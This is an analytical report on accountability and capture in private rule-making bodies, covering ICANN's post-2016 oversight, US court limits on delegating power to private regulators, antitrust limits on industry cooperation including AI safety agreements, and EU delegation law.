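Under the IANA contract, ICANN checked each proposed change to the root zone. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, then approved it, and Verisign, the company that runs .com, edited the file. ICANN's *Affirmation of Commitments* (2009) did not change this arrangement. The internet scholar Milton Mueller said in Intellectual Property Watch's *Global oversight for ICANN US role in core infrastructure unchanged* (2009) that the contract still gave Washington "life-or-death power" over ICANN's authority. NTIA used some of that power in March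 2012, when it announced that no bid to renew the contract met its requirements, which included stricter rules on conflicts of interest. ICANN had to bid again before it won the contract that July.

NTIA announced in March 2014 that it wanted to hand over its role. Governments had argued at a 2012 United Nations conference about how much control they should have over the internet, and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about US surveillance had damaged trust in the US government, though they didn't involve ICANN. Among other conditions, NTIA required any plan to have broad support from the people involved, keep the domain name system secure and stable, and not put a government or intergovernmental body in NTIA's place.

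Most participants in ICANN's work supported ending US supervision, but many feared a board that answered to nobody. They insisted on new checks before the contract ended, and tested their proposals against 38 imagined crises, such as insolvency or capture by a group of governments. Drazek, Carter and colleagues, who helped prepare the handover, recall in a 2022 assessment that the work took a year longer than planned. At the last moment, four US states sued to stop the transition. A federal judge in Texas refused to block it on September 30, 2016, and the contract lapsed that night.

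### How ICANN turns policy into binding rules

FINRA's rules bind brokers because federal law requires them to join FINRA. ICANN instead relies on contracts with the registries and with registrars, the retailers that sell domain names to the public. In these contracts, registries and registrars agree to follow future ICANN policies on certain subjects.

1. A council that represents registries, registrars, businesses and noncommercial users takes up a problem.
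2. A working group drafts a policy and invites public comments.
3. The council votes and sends the policy to ICANN's board, which decides whether to adopt it.
4. The policy binds registries and registrars through their existing contracts.
5. Registrars write the relevant terms into their agreements with customers.

A person who buys a .com name agrees to ICANN's 1999 procedure for trademark disputes and can lose the name to a trademark owner without a court case.

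The board can also act before it consults. ICANN's contracts used to require registrars to publish each customer's name, address and telephone number. When EU privacy law made this risky in May 2018, the board issued a temporary rule that let registrars hide most of the data. The council then spent years working out a permanent policy.

Some important rules don't go through the council. ICANN's staff negotiate the price and renewal terms of each registry's contract directly with the registry. In *ICANN, Inc.*, Mueller (2009) argued that lobbying of the board and staff settled most key questions, whatever the official process. He also described how the allocation of council votes favored business. Until 2009, registries and registrars had 12 of the 27 votes, three groups with a common interest in protecting trademarks had nine, and noncommercial users had three.

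Consultants hired by ICANN recommended a more even split in 2006, and the board agreed in 2008 to give noncommercial users six seats. Business groups objected. In July 2009 the board declared the noncommercial group "not sufficiently representative" and filled three of its six seats itself. Its choices included the leader of an association of large corporate telecommunications customers and a trademark lawyer for the American Red Cross. Mueller belonged to the noncommercial group, so he had a stake in the dispute, but the sequence fits Carpenter and Moss's description of capture quite well, because business put pressure on a published proposal and the board then retreated in the direction business wanted.

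### What replaced the US government

The main new check is the Empowered Community, a legal body with five participants. Three represent the groups that make policy for internet addresses, country-code domains and generic domains such as .com. The other two are the Governmental Advisory Committee and the At-Large Advisory Committee, which speaks for ordinary users. The community can:

- appoint and remove individual directors, or recall the whole board except the president
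- reject ICANN's budgets, its strategic plans and ordinary changes to its bylaws
- withhold consent from changes to its most important bylaws and from major asset sales
- inspect ICANN's records
- start an independent review

BTW Media's *The Empowered Community that is not a member* explains that the Empowered Community is ICANN's "sole designator". Under California law, this means that it formally chooses the directors, though other bodies pick the candidates, and can therefore remove them. Most decisions need the support of three participants, with no more than one opposed. Rejecting a budget or recalling the board requires four supporters.

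The community cannot veto a policy, a contract or a new domain. It can only ask the board to reconsider or claim that ICANN violated its articles or bylaws. Outside arbitrators decide such claims through the Independent Review Process, and anyone harmed by a violation can bring a case. The arbitrators' findings have been binding since 2016, but the arbitrators can only declare a violation, not rewrite a contract or award damages.

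Governments have more influence than their single vote in the community gives them. If they agree on advice without formal objection, the board needs a 60% vote to reject it. In return, the governments' committee cannot vote when the community challenges a board decision based on such advice.

ICANN also moved the IANA work into a separate affiliate, so that the community could take the work away from ICANN if it was done badly. A committee of the affiliate's customers monitors the affiliate's performance every month.

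### Which of these powers has the community used?

The Empowered Community regularly appoints directors and approves changes to important bylaws. In June 2026 it met in Seville to consider two such changes, both about the timing and staffing of IANA oversight. The transcript (ICANN, 2026) records no opposition. Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal* described the community's early work as little more than approving appointments and rubber-stamping the budget.

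When Drazek and colleagues wrote in 2022, the Empowered Community had never rejected an ICANN budget or removed a director. They took this as a sign that the threat alone is enough to restrain the board. They may be right, but the record would be the same if the community were afraid to use its powers or didn't bother to.

The At-Large committee has since tried twice to force a confrontation over the reviews that ICANN promised the US government in 2009. ICANN could cancel that promise at any time, so the community had the reviews written into the bylaws before the transition. One of them examines ICANN's accountability. Its last report came out in May 2020, and ICANN then postponed the next review. In June 2025 the committee petitioned for that review to begin, but the other participants rejected the petition.

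On May 3, 2026, the board approved a bylaw that would pause the overdue reviews while the community redesigned them. ALAC petitioned to reject it. In its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026), ALAC calculated that the next accountability review might not report until September 2029, nine years after the last. It also accused ICANN of putting new domains, which bring in revenue, ahead of its duties. ALAC's chair told the other participants that it might be better for ICANN to stay in breach of its bylaws than to change them in this way. The petition needed support from just one of those participants, but none had offered it by the June 9 deadline, according to the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026).

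The other participants may simply have thought a pause was sensible because a redesign was already under way. But these reviews were part of what replaced US supervision, and ICANN missed its own deadlines for years without penalty.

### Independent review: .xxx and .africa

ICM Registry applied in 2004 to run .xxx, a domain for pornography, and ICANN's board voted in June 2005 to negotiate a contract. Conservative groups in the United States campaigned against the domain, and the Commerce Department, which supervised ICANN, asked it to delay. The board rejected the application in March 2007. The department had passed political pressure on to ICANN, much as Congress did with FASB.

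ICM brought the first independent review and later said the review had cost $5 million. In February 2010 the arbitrators ruled for ICM by two to one. They found that the board had accepted in 2005 that ICM met the criteria, and that its later reversal did not follow neutral, objective and fair policy. Such rulings were only advisory at the time, but the board approved .xxx in March 2011 over the objections of several governments.

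In 2012, DotConnectAfrica, a trust based in Mauritius, applied to run the .africa domain, competing with a South African registry backed by the African Union. The governments' committee advised ICANN in April 2013 to stop DotConnectAfrica's application, and the board did so. In July 2015, arbitrators ruled that ICANN had broken its own rules by acting on the advice without asking the governments for their reasons.

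After DotConnectAfrica won its review, ICANN resumed evaluating its application, which failed because the trust could not show enough support from African governments. The trust sued in California, which delayed .africa by about a year. ICANN added the domain to the root in February 2017, with the South African registry in charge. DotConnectAfrica probably lost for a good reason, since the rules required that government support.

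### The price of .org, and the attempt to sell it

The Public Interest Registry, a nonprofit that belongs to the Internet Society, runs the .org domain, which many charities use. Its contract used to limit price increases to 10% a year. In 2019 ICANN proposed to remove the limit and asked for comments. It received more than 3,200, nearly all of them opposed, but removed the limit on June 30.

ICANN's staff argued that .org should have the same standard contract as newer domains. But a charity that has used an address for 20 years can't easily switch to another, so competition from newer domains gives it little protection from price increases. Prices for .com still have a limit because Verisign has a separate agreement with the Commerce Department. The change to .org's contract helped the registry, but there is little public evidence that the registry caused it, so the case for calling this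 capture is incomplete.

The registrar Namecheap asked for an independent review in February 2020. In December 2022 the arbitrators found that ICANN had violated its duty to be open by effectively making the decision in private. They left the contract in force and recommended that the board consider whether to bring back price limits. ICANN lost all three of these reviews, but only ICM got the result it had originally wanted.

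In November 2019, less than five months after the limit ended, the Internet Society agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The registry would have become a for-profit company with $360 million of debt. A former chief executive of ICANN had advised Ethos. Nonprofits protested that the new owner would have every reason to raise prices, and ICANN had to decide whether to approve the change of control. Domain Incite reported that ICANN refused to release more information about the deal.

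On April 15, 2020, California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, urged ICANN to reject the sale and warned that his office would take whatever action was necessary to protect the nonprofit community. The attorney general supervises ICANN because it is a California public benefit corporation. ICANN's board refused its consent on April 30.

Drazek and colleagues partly credit the Empowered Community for this result, because directors knew it could challenge them. But no participant had started a petition. More convincing explanations are a law enforcement official's public warning two weeks before the vote, and the debt and loss of nonprofit status, which the board also cited. Some people in ICANN's community worried that lobbyists would now go to the attorney general whenever they disliked a decision. ICANN could not easily escape by moving to another state or country, since that would require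 the votes of three-quarters of its directors and the Empowered Community's approval.

### Can participation replace accountability?

Mueller's argument in 2009 was that ICANN invited people to take part in order to avoid being controlled. He listed four ways to hold an organization to account:

| Method | How it works | ICANN in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Members or voters choose the leaders | No |
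| Exit | Customers can go to a competitor | No |
| External | A court or regulator can overrule it | Weak |
| Voice | People can express their views | Extensive |

Voice is the weakest of these on its own, because the board can listen and still do what it wants. The comments on .org prices ten years later are a clear example of his point.

ICANN once had a form of direct accountability to internet users. The Commerce Department had pressed it to let them elect half of the board, and in 2000 they elected some directors. One of them, Auerbach, could inspect ICANN's accounts only after suing it, which took 18 months. In 2002 ICANN replaced the elections with the At-Large committee. A nominating committee that meets in private now chooses half of the 16 voting directors.

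Mueller also co-wrote the favorable 2022 assessment. This fits his earlier criticism better than it may seem, because in 2009 he had called for stronger independent review and a way to recall directors, and the transition provided both. His older objection that ICANN's insiders review one another is still partly valid, since the Empowered Community consists of groups that already take part in ICANN's work. Another co-author, Keith Drazek, worked for Verisign, which depends on ICANN for its largest business. The assessment's general verdict therefore deserves less weight than the events it describes.

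The evidence supports the claim that the root stayed stable. Before the handover, ICANN and Verisign ran the old and new systems for editing the root zone side by side for 90 days and checked that they produced identical files. In October 2017, ICANN was due to replace the cryptographic key that lets computers confirm that root records are genuine. Data suggested that some networks were not ready, so ICANN waited a year and then made the change without serious trouble.

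The root has also remained outside government control. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains. ICANN refused within days, saying it had no authority to impose sanctions. If NTIA had still been approving changes to the root, Ukraine could have made the same request to Washington, and any answer would have looked like American foreign policy.

The legal scholar Kal Raustiala argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2017 that Washington was right to give up control because the special American role gave other governments an argument for moving ICANN's work to the United Nations. States that censor the internet would have had more say there. The work has not moved to the UN since, which is consistent with his argument but doesn't prove it, because it had not moved under the US contract either.

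The legal force of the new checks is still disputed. Auerbach doubts that an outside body can overrule a corporation's directors under California law. John Curran, a longtime internet administrator, replied to him on CircleID that ICANN and its directors behave as if the powers are enforceable. A court is unlikely to settle the matter until the community uses one of its stronger powers against the board's wishes.

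ICANN no longer exercises delegated private authority in the strict sense, because the United States cannot take back the authority it gave. Its role is now closer to entrepreneurial private authority, though a registry that refuses ICANN's terms has no alternative body to turn to.

| Question | ICANN |
|---|---|
| Who drafts the rules? | Working groups of industry and users draft policies; ICANN's staff draft contracts |
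| Who can veto or rewrite them? | The board decides on policies; the Empowered Community can block budgets and bylaws; no public agency has a veto |
| Who sits on the board? | Eight directors from a nominating committee, seven from groups within ICANN, and the president; no seats reserved for public governors |
| Who pays? | Registries and registrars, mostly through fees on each name, which customers ultimately bear |
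| What is the sanction? | Loss of the contract, which ends a company's business in the domains it covers |
| What is published? | Contracts, comments, board resolutions and most policy debates; the choice of directors and some board discussions stay private |
| Who hears appeals? | The board itself, then independent arbitrators; courts in some cases |

### The new domains of 2026

In 2026 ICANN took applications for new generic domains for the first time since 2012, at a fee of $227,000 each. Murphy (2026) reported in *New gTLDs* that ICANN received more than 1,600 applications by the August 12 deadline, about 300 fewer than in 2012. At full price, these would bring in over $360 million, although ICANN sets the fee to cover its costs and gives discounts to some applicants from poorer regions.

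By November 16, 1,606 applications for domain endings remained, 333 of them for brand names, according to EconoTimes' *ICANN Opens Comment Period for 1,606 Proposed Domain Endings* (2026). EconoTimes' *ICANN Sets March 16 Deadline for 2026 Domain Application Comments* (2026) reports that 705 applications, in 226 groups, compete for the same or similar names. If only one application in each group succeeds, 479 of the 705 will fail.

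ICANN has changed how rival applicants for the same domain settle their contests. In the 2012 round, they could hold a private auction and share the winner's payment among the losers, so an applicant could profit from applying for a domain it did not intend to run. CircleID's *After the Close* (2026) describes a rule in the new applicants' guidebook that bans private settlements. Rivals who cannot avoid a conflict will go to an auction that ICANN runs, and ICANN will receive the money. The ban removes an abuse, but it also gives ICANN a financial interest in contests that it supervises.

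The public can comment on the applications until March 16, 2027, and governments can advise the board to reject them. This is the first full round since the transition, so applicants who think ICANN has broken its rules can seek binding review from the start, though the arbitrators still cannot award anyone a domain.

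## What legal limits do courts place on private rule-making?

Registries and registrars accept ICANN's rules by contract, so ICANN does not need a public agency to approve them. US law is stricter when a private body's rules have the force of law. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, such a body may hold government power only if a public agency makes the final decisions. Judges broadly agree on that principle but disagree about how much control the agency needs, especially over investigations and penalties. The main test case concerns the regulation of horse racing, and the federal government has asked the Supreme Court to hear it.

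### Two coal laws

In 1935 Congress tried to stabilize the soft-coal industry by letting part of it make rules for the rest. Companies that produced more than two-thirds of the country's coal could agree with representatives of most miners on maximum working hours, which then applied to every mine. Similar groups could set minimum wages in each district. A mine owner who refused to take part faced a prohibitive tax and could not sell coal to the government or its contractors, so the Supreme Court treated the rules as compulsory.

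The Court struck the law down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Justice George Sutherland objected that it gave the majority "the power to regulate the affairs of an unwilling minority" (quoted in Balkinization's *a modest revision of accepted wisdom*, 2017). He presumed that officials would be disinterested, but coal producers had interests that might conflict with those of their competitors. For example, a large company could support a minimum wage that a smaller rival could not afford.

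Congress tried again in 1937. This time boards of coal producers could propose minimum prices, but a public commission set them and could approve, reject or change any proposal. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940).

### Who has the last word on a rule?

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 gave a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises the Authority. Justice Department lawyers Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) write in *Brief for the Federal Respondents* that Congress modeled the arrangement on the SEC's supervision of brokers' self-regulatory organizations. Four of the Authority's nine board members come from the racing industry and five from outside it.

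The original Act did not give the FTC the SEC's power to change a rule on policy grounds. The FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the Act. When people objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC told them that it had no power to question the Authority's views. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held that this arrangement violated the private nondelegation doctrine.

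Congress quickly amended the Act to let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, nearly the same wording that gives the SEC power over FINRA's rules. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rule-making process have upheld it, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), an overview by the law firm FBT Gibbons. In the Fifth Circuit's latest opinion, *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), Judge Duncan explained that the problem had been the agency's inability to second-guess the rules, not the fact that a private body proposed them.

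The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a different private body in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for people who would otherwise lack it. A private company projects how much money the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the projections to set each carrier's contribution. Challengers said the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures. The Court considered it enough that the figures could not take effect without the agency's "say-so, regardless of how freely given", as the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports.

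This test is easy to pass. A court asks whether the agency could have rejected the proposal, not how often it has rejected proposals or whether its staff understood this one. The SEC already had strong powers over the NASD when it missed the dealers' quoting convention, so a ruling that an arrangement is constitutional is little evidence of how well the supervision works. FINRA rules that can take effect without the SEC's consent, such as some fee changes, may still fail the test.

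The FCC's contractor was also an easy case. The Court said that the company made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic", and that the FCC appointed its board and approved its budget. The FTC does neither for the racing Authority, but the Fifth Circuit thought this difference mattered much less than the FTC's final say over each rule.

A private body can also lose in court on more ordinary grounds. In April 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky rejected the Authority's formula for charging racetracks because the Authority had not adequately justified basing fees on prize money. The racetrack company Churchill Downs had sued over a bill of about $2 million. The Authority now charges according to the number of horses that start.

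### Who may search, fine and expel?

An agency can review a private body's proposed rule before it takes effect. But the agency usually sees a penalty only after the private body's investigators have demanded records, searched buildings and decided whom to charge.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, faced this problem in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). FINRA had ordered the brokerage Alpine to stop certain practices, concluded that it had disobeyed, and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it. Expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed the case. The court held that Alpine would probably win its private nondelegation claim, because an expelled brokerage could go out of business before any public official had reviewed the decision. It let FINRA continue the proceeding but barred it from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case or the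 deadline for requesting review had passed.

The ruling was preliminary and narrow. It did not declare FINRA unconstitutional or require the SEC to approve every fine in advance. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

The Fifth Circuit went much further on June 11, 2026, when it struck down all the racing Authority's enforcement powers. By then the Authority had listed 3,307 rulings. Duncan describes a case in which three private investigators questioned a woman in a small room and searched her barn and her mother's car. The Authority fined her $55,000 and banned her from racing for four years, and she later settled. In another case, a veterinarian had left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. He received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban, and the FTC declined to review the decision.

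The FTC can reconsider a penalty from scratch, but only at the end of the process, and the penalty applies in the meantime unless an official suspends it. The Authority can also sue for an injunction without the FTC's involvement. Duncan compared this to a city that lets car enthusiasts pull drivers over and ticket them, with the mayor reviewing the fines. Most people would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the speed limit despite the mayor's review.

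The Authority had defended itself by pointing to FINRA. The court found that the SEC has much more control over FINRA than the FTC has over the Authority:

| Power of the agency | SEC over FINRA | FTC over the racing Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Change the private body's rules | Yes | Yes, since Congress amended the Act |
| Review penalties | Yes | Yes |
| Investigate and punish violations itself | Yes | No |
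| Decide whether to sue violators in court | Yes | No, the Authority decides |
| Remove directors | Yes, for cause | No |
| Withdraw the body's regulatory role | Yes | No |

The court gave no opinion on whether FINRA is constitutional, but it noted that the older decisions upholding FINRA had not considered a private nondelegation challenge to its enforcement powers.

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, had upheld the same racing law for the second time six months earlier. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the Authority "yields to FTC supervision", according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The court reasoned that the FTC can control enforcement by writing rules about it, such as a ban on overly broad subpoenas. The Fifth Circuit replied that an agency cannot use a rule to take back a power that Congress gave to someone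 else.

The two courts were also deciding whether to strike down the law as a whole, which requires a challenger to show that it could never operate lawfully. Sauer and colleagues give the example of a jockey who whips a horse too often. The Authority imposes a penalty after watching a video of the race, and the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself. This review is a good reason not to strike down the whole law, but it is a much weaker defense of a barn search, because the FTC cannot undo a search by reviewing it afterwards.

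The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold, and the racing law remains in force in most of the states it covers. Oklahoma and other challengers asked the Supreme Court in May to review the Sixth Circuit's decision. In August the federal government and the Authority asked the Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision instead, and the government wants Oklahoma's case to wait. The Eighth Circuit, which had also upheld the law, had not issued a new decision by July. Individual trainers are bringing claims about jury trials and fair procedure, and courts have let several of these claims proceed.

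### The president's power over the supervisors

The private nondelegation doctrine requires the private body to be subordinate to a public agency. Two other Supreme Court decisions have given the president more control over such agencies.

The first, *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), concerned the board that oversees auditors. The SEC appointed the board's members but could remove them only for good cause, and everyone in the case assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause. The Court held, five to four, that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It left the board in place but struck down its members' protection, so the SEC can now dismiss them at will.

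*Trump v. Slaughter* removed the upper layer of protection from dismissal at the FTC. Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, sued after President Trump fired her. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress could not limit the president's power to remove FTC commissioners, and overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress "may not foist those agencies upon the President", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*.

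Roberts left room for exceptions, naming the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as offices that do not necessarily hold executive power (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). On the same day, the Court ruled that the administration had wrongly denied a Federal Reserve official the chance to argue her case before firing her (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). The SEC is unlikely to qualify for a similar exception because it writes rules and prosecutes violations much as the FTC does, and the Exchange Act has never expressly protected its commissioners from dismissal.

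For this reason, some people now see a private board as better insulated from politics than an agency. For example, only the racing Authority's own board can remove one of its directors, by a two-thirds vote, while the president can dismiss the FTC commissioners who supervise the Authority.

This protects the directors' jobs but not their rules. A president who dislikes a private body's rule can press the agency to rewrite it, and can replace commissioners who refuse. Congress could protect the rules by weakening the agency's powers, but the body would then be more likely to fail the private nondelegation test. A private board can still make political interference slower and more visible, because the agency has to overrule it in public.

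### The objection to a "FINRA for AI"

The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free markets, argues that Congress cannot create a FINRA for AI because FINRA itself is unconstitutional. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, its lawyer Morgan (2026) bases this argument on the Constitution's Appointments Clause. The clause requires the president to appoint officers of the United States with the Senate's consent, although Congress can let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint less senior ones. The people who examine firms, enforce federal law and write rules for FINRA were not appointed in any of these ways. The foundation has made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

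Congress could give a public agency the power to approve and amend the AI body's rules. Those powers saved the racing Authority's rule-making from a private nondelegation claim, which is about how closely an agency supervises a private body. They would not answer Morgan's objection, which is about how the people who run the body got their jobs, because closer supervision would not change that.

The Fifth Circuit addressed this more directly in the racing case, where it rejected a racetrack owner's argument that the Authority's directors were really federal officers. It relied on *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), in which the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government. Congress had created Amtrak by a special law to serve public goals, and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The racing Authority, by contrast, was a Delaware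 corporation that already existed when the Act passed, and the government appoints none of its board. By the same reasoning, FINRA is probably private too, so the Appointments Clause would not apply to it.

The Supreme Court could still adopt Morgan's view. In 2007 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that the Appointments Clause covers anyone with significant and continuing government authority, even a private employee. Duncan wrote that only the Supreme Court could replace the *Lebron* test with that one. If it did, FINRA and any AI body built like it would be in serious legal difficulty.

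Congress could avoid the problem by creating a body whose members a public agency appoints, as it did with the auditors' board. This would largely answer Morgan, but the members would lose the protection from dismissal that makes a private board attractive. PIABA's request for publicly appointed FINRA governors involves the same trade-off, because public appointment would make FINRA more accountable but also move it closer to being part of the government.

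### When competitors may agree on rules

Companies can also write safety rules together without authority from Congress, as nuclear operators did through INPO. The main legal limit is then antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times its losses.

Agency supervision can make an agreement immune from antitrust law, but only for the conduct the agency supervises. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct wires to two Texas securities dealers and refused to tell the dealers why. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied, partly because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court held that the exchange's fixed commissions were immune. Price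 fixing is normally one of the plainest antitrust violations, but the SEC had power over these commissions and had reviewed them for years. Without immunity, a lawsuit could have penalized the exchange for something its regulator allowed. The Nasdaq dealers could not have made that argument, because the SEC had never approved their quoting convention.

The Court applies a stricter test to state boards than the one in *Consumers' Research*. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a state board made up mostly of practicing dentists had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The board was a state agency, but the Court denied it antitrust immunity because no disinterested official had reviewed what it did. A supervisor must review the substance of such decisions, and an unused power to veto them is not enough. This test would matter if a state handed AI rules to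 a board of developers.

Good intentions do not exempt private bodies from antitrust law either. An engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected that defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) because Congress had decided in favor of competition. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies had packed a standards association's meeting with new members and won a vote, 394 to 390, to keep plastic pipe for electrical wiring out of a safety code. Many state and local governments routinely adopted the code as law, but the Court refused to treat the companies' conduct as protected lobbying.

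Much cooperation on AI safety would still be lawful. When companies share research on dangerous behavior or agree on how to run a test, a court weighs the benefits against any harm to competition. An agreement to delay new models is legally far riskier, because it restricts what customers can buy.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The case looks weak if it rests only on those public statements, because the subscribers must show that the companies agreed with one another. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behavior by competitors does not by itself show an agreement. Companies may also jointly ask the government to restrict their whole industry, even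 if they would profit from the restriction. Evidence of a private deal on release dates would make the case much stronger.

Even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers nervous about safety meetings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work did not have to wait for one. In November 2026, two months after the subscribers sued, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about such a waiver in *AI & Antitrust*. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

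Guidance from regulators is probably enough to protect companies that share research and test methods. It would not protect an agreement to hold back models, because private plaintiffs can sue even when regulators approve of it. Such an agreement would need a law that exempts it or supervision by an agency with real power over its terms. Supervision would also let somebody outside the industry check whether a delay serves safety or only the companies' profits.

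### How the European Union limits delegation

EU courts pay more attention to how much discretion a private body receives. In *Meroni v. High Authority* (1958), an Italian steelmaker challenged charges that two private-law bodies had calculated under a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal. The European Court of Justice held that a European institution could delegate clearly defined executive powers, but not a wide discretion to make policy. The delegated powers also had to carry the same conditions that applied to the institution, such as a duty to give reasons. The Court has since relaxed the limit on discretion somewhat for public agencies. In 2014 it upheld the EU securities regulator's power to ban short selling in emergencies, because the law set precise conditions.

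The EU still relies heavily on private standards. The European Commission asks a standards body for a technical standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's official journal. Products that meet such a harmonised standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but following the standard is usually easiest.

In *James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder sued the supplier of crushed stone that had damaged a building in Dublin. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for the stone. The Court of Justice held that the standard formed part of EU law, even though a private organization had written it, and that the Court could therefore interpret it.

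That ruling made it harder to justify charging people to read the standards. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel. The Commission refused, citing copyright. In March 2024 the Court ruled for the nonprofits because people need to be able to read the law that applies to them. Standards bodies sell their standards, so the 2024 ruling threatens part of their income. The EU's AI Act also relies on harmonised standards, and the same argument for free access would apply to them.

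## Which features kept private rule-makers accountable, and which led to capture?

A private body can satisfy the courts and still favor its industry. Comparing the answers to the seven questions shows how differently the four cases work.

| Question | FINRA | FASB and IASB | INPO | ICANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the rules? | Its staff | Their staff and board members | Its staff, with industry help | Working groups draft policies; staff draft contracts |
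| Who can veto or rewrite them? | The SEC | The SEC for FASB; each country for the IASB | No public agency | The board; the Empowered Community can block budgets and bylaws |
| Who sits on the board? | A public majority, which FINRA has asked to end | Mostly full-time members who have left their old jobs | Chief executives of utilities | Directors whom a nominating committee and ICANN's own groups pick |
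| Who pays? | Member firms | Public companies, by compulsory fee, for FASB; largely voluntary donors for the IASB | Utilities | Registries and registrars |
| What is the sanction? | Anything from a fine to expulsion | None of their own | A bad grade in front of peers and costlier insurance | Loss of the contract |
| What is published? | Rules and disciplinary decisions | Drafts, comments, debates and dissents | Very little | Contracts, comments and most debates |
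| Who hears appeals? | An internal council, the SEC, then a court | Nobody, formally | Nobody outside INPO for a grade | The board, then arbitrators, and sometimes a court |

INPO looks worst on most of these rows, yet there is reasonable evidence that it made nuclear plants safer. Counting the rows on which a private regulator does well is therefore a poor way to judge it.

### An agency that can rewrite the rules

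The SEC could act without waiting for the NASD, and in 1997 the SEC's own rules helped to narrow Nasdaq spreads. But the SEC had missed the dealers' quoting convention until two academics exposed it, so publicity may have mattered as much as legal authority.

An agency gets much of its information from the body it supervises, so it may not notice for years if that body stops looking for problems. Supervision can also let politicians influence the body's decisions, as when the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay the .xxx domain.

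ICANN has kept the root stable since US supervision ended, but that is weak evidence that it never needed a supervisor. Almost every registry wants a stable root, so keeping it stable rarely requires ICANN to resist the companies that pay it. When a registry's interests conflicted with those of its customers over the price of .org, ICANN sided with the registry.

### Public seats and compulsory fees

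The NASD failed both with and without a majority of public members on its board, so its record does not show whether such a majority helps. The 1996 settlement also changed too much else at once for anyone to isolate the effect of the board seats. And a public majority does little to make a board answerable to voters if the board picks its own public members, as FINRA's does.

FASB's history is only weak evidence for compulsory funding. It won the fight over stock options after it got its fee, but by then it also had new allies, and it gave way over bank losses in 2009 despite the fee. The auditors are a clearer example. In 2000 their professional body refused to pay for reviews that the SEC wanted, the kind of refusal that a compulsory fee prevents.

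### Sanctions, publication and appeal

INPO's grades persuaded some utilities to change, but Philadelphia Electric held out until the NRC shut Peach Bottom, so the sanction utilities fear most may be the NRC's. The NASD could punish a dealer far more severely than INPO can punish a utility, but dealers had a large say in whom it pursued, and severe penalties are of little use when the people who might face them decide when to apply them.

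Publication helped most when it covered results. Christie and Schultz exposed the Nasdaq dealers using only price quotes, and FINRA's public records let economists count repeat offenders. Openness about procedure did much less for the charities that opposed higher .org prices. INPO is an exception because it publishes almost nothing, but its insurer can read the grades and the NRC hears of serious problems, so two well-informed outsiders can act on what it finds.

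Appeals to an outside body mostly protect the companies and people being regulated, so they probably make a private rule-maker fairer to its members but no stricter with them. An appeal got ICM Registry its domain, and brokers can appeal their fines. But customers could not appeal the NASD's decision not to act against a dealer, which was the kind of failure that cost investors money. Namecheap won its case over .org on behalf of a wider group of customers, but the price limits did not come back.

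### Shared fate

Nuclear operators police one another to prevent accidents, while Nasdaq dealers did so to keep spreads wide. Peer pressure helps the public only if firms fear the same outcome that harms the public. Regional markets, a mutual insurer and a strict public regulator also supported this peer pressure among nuclear operators.

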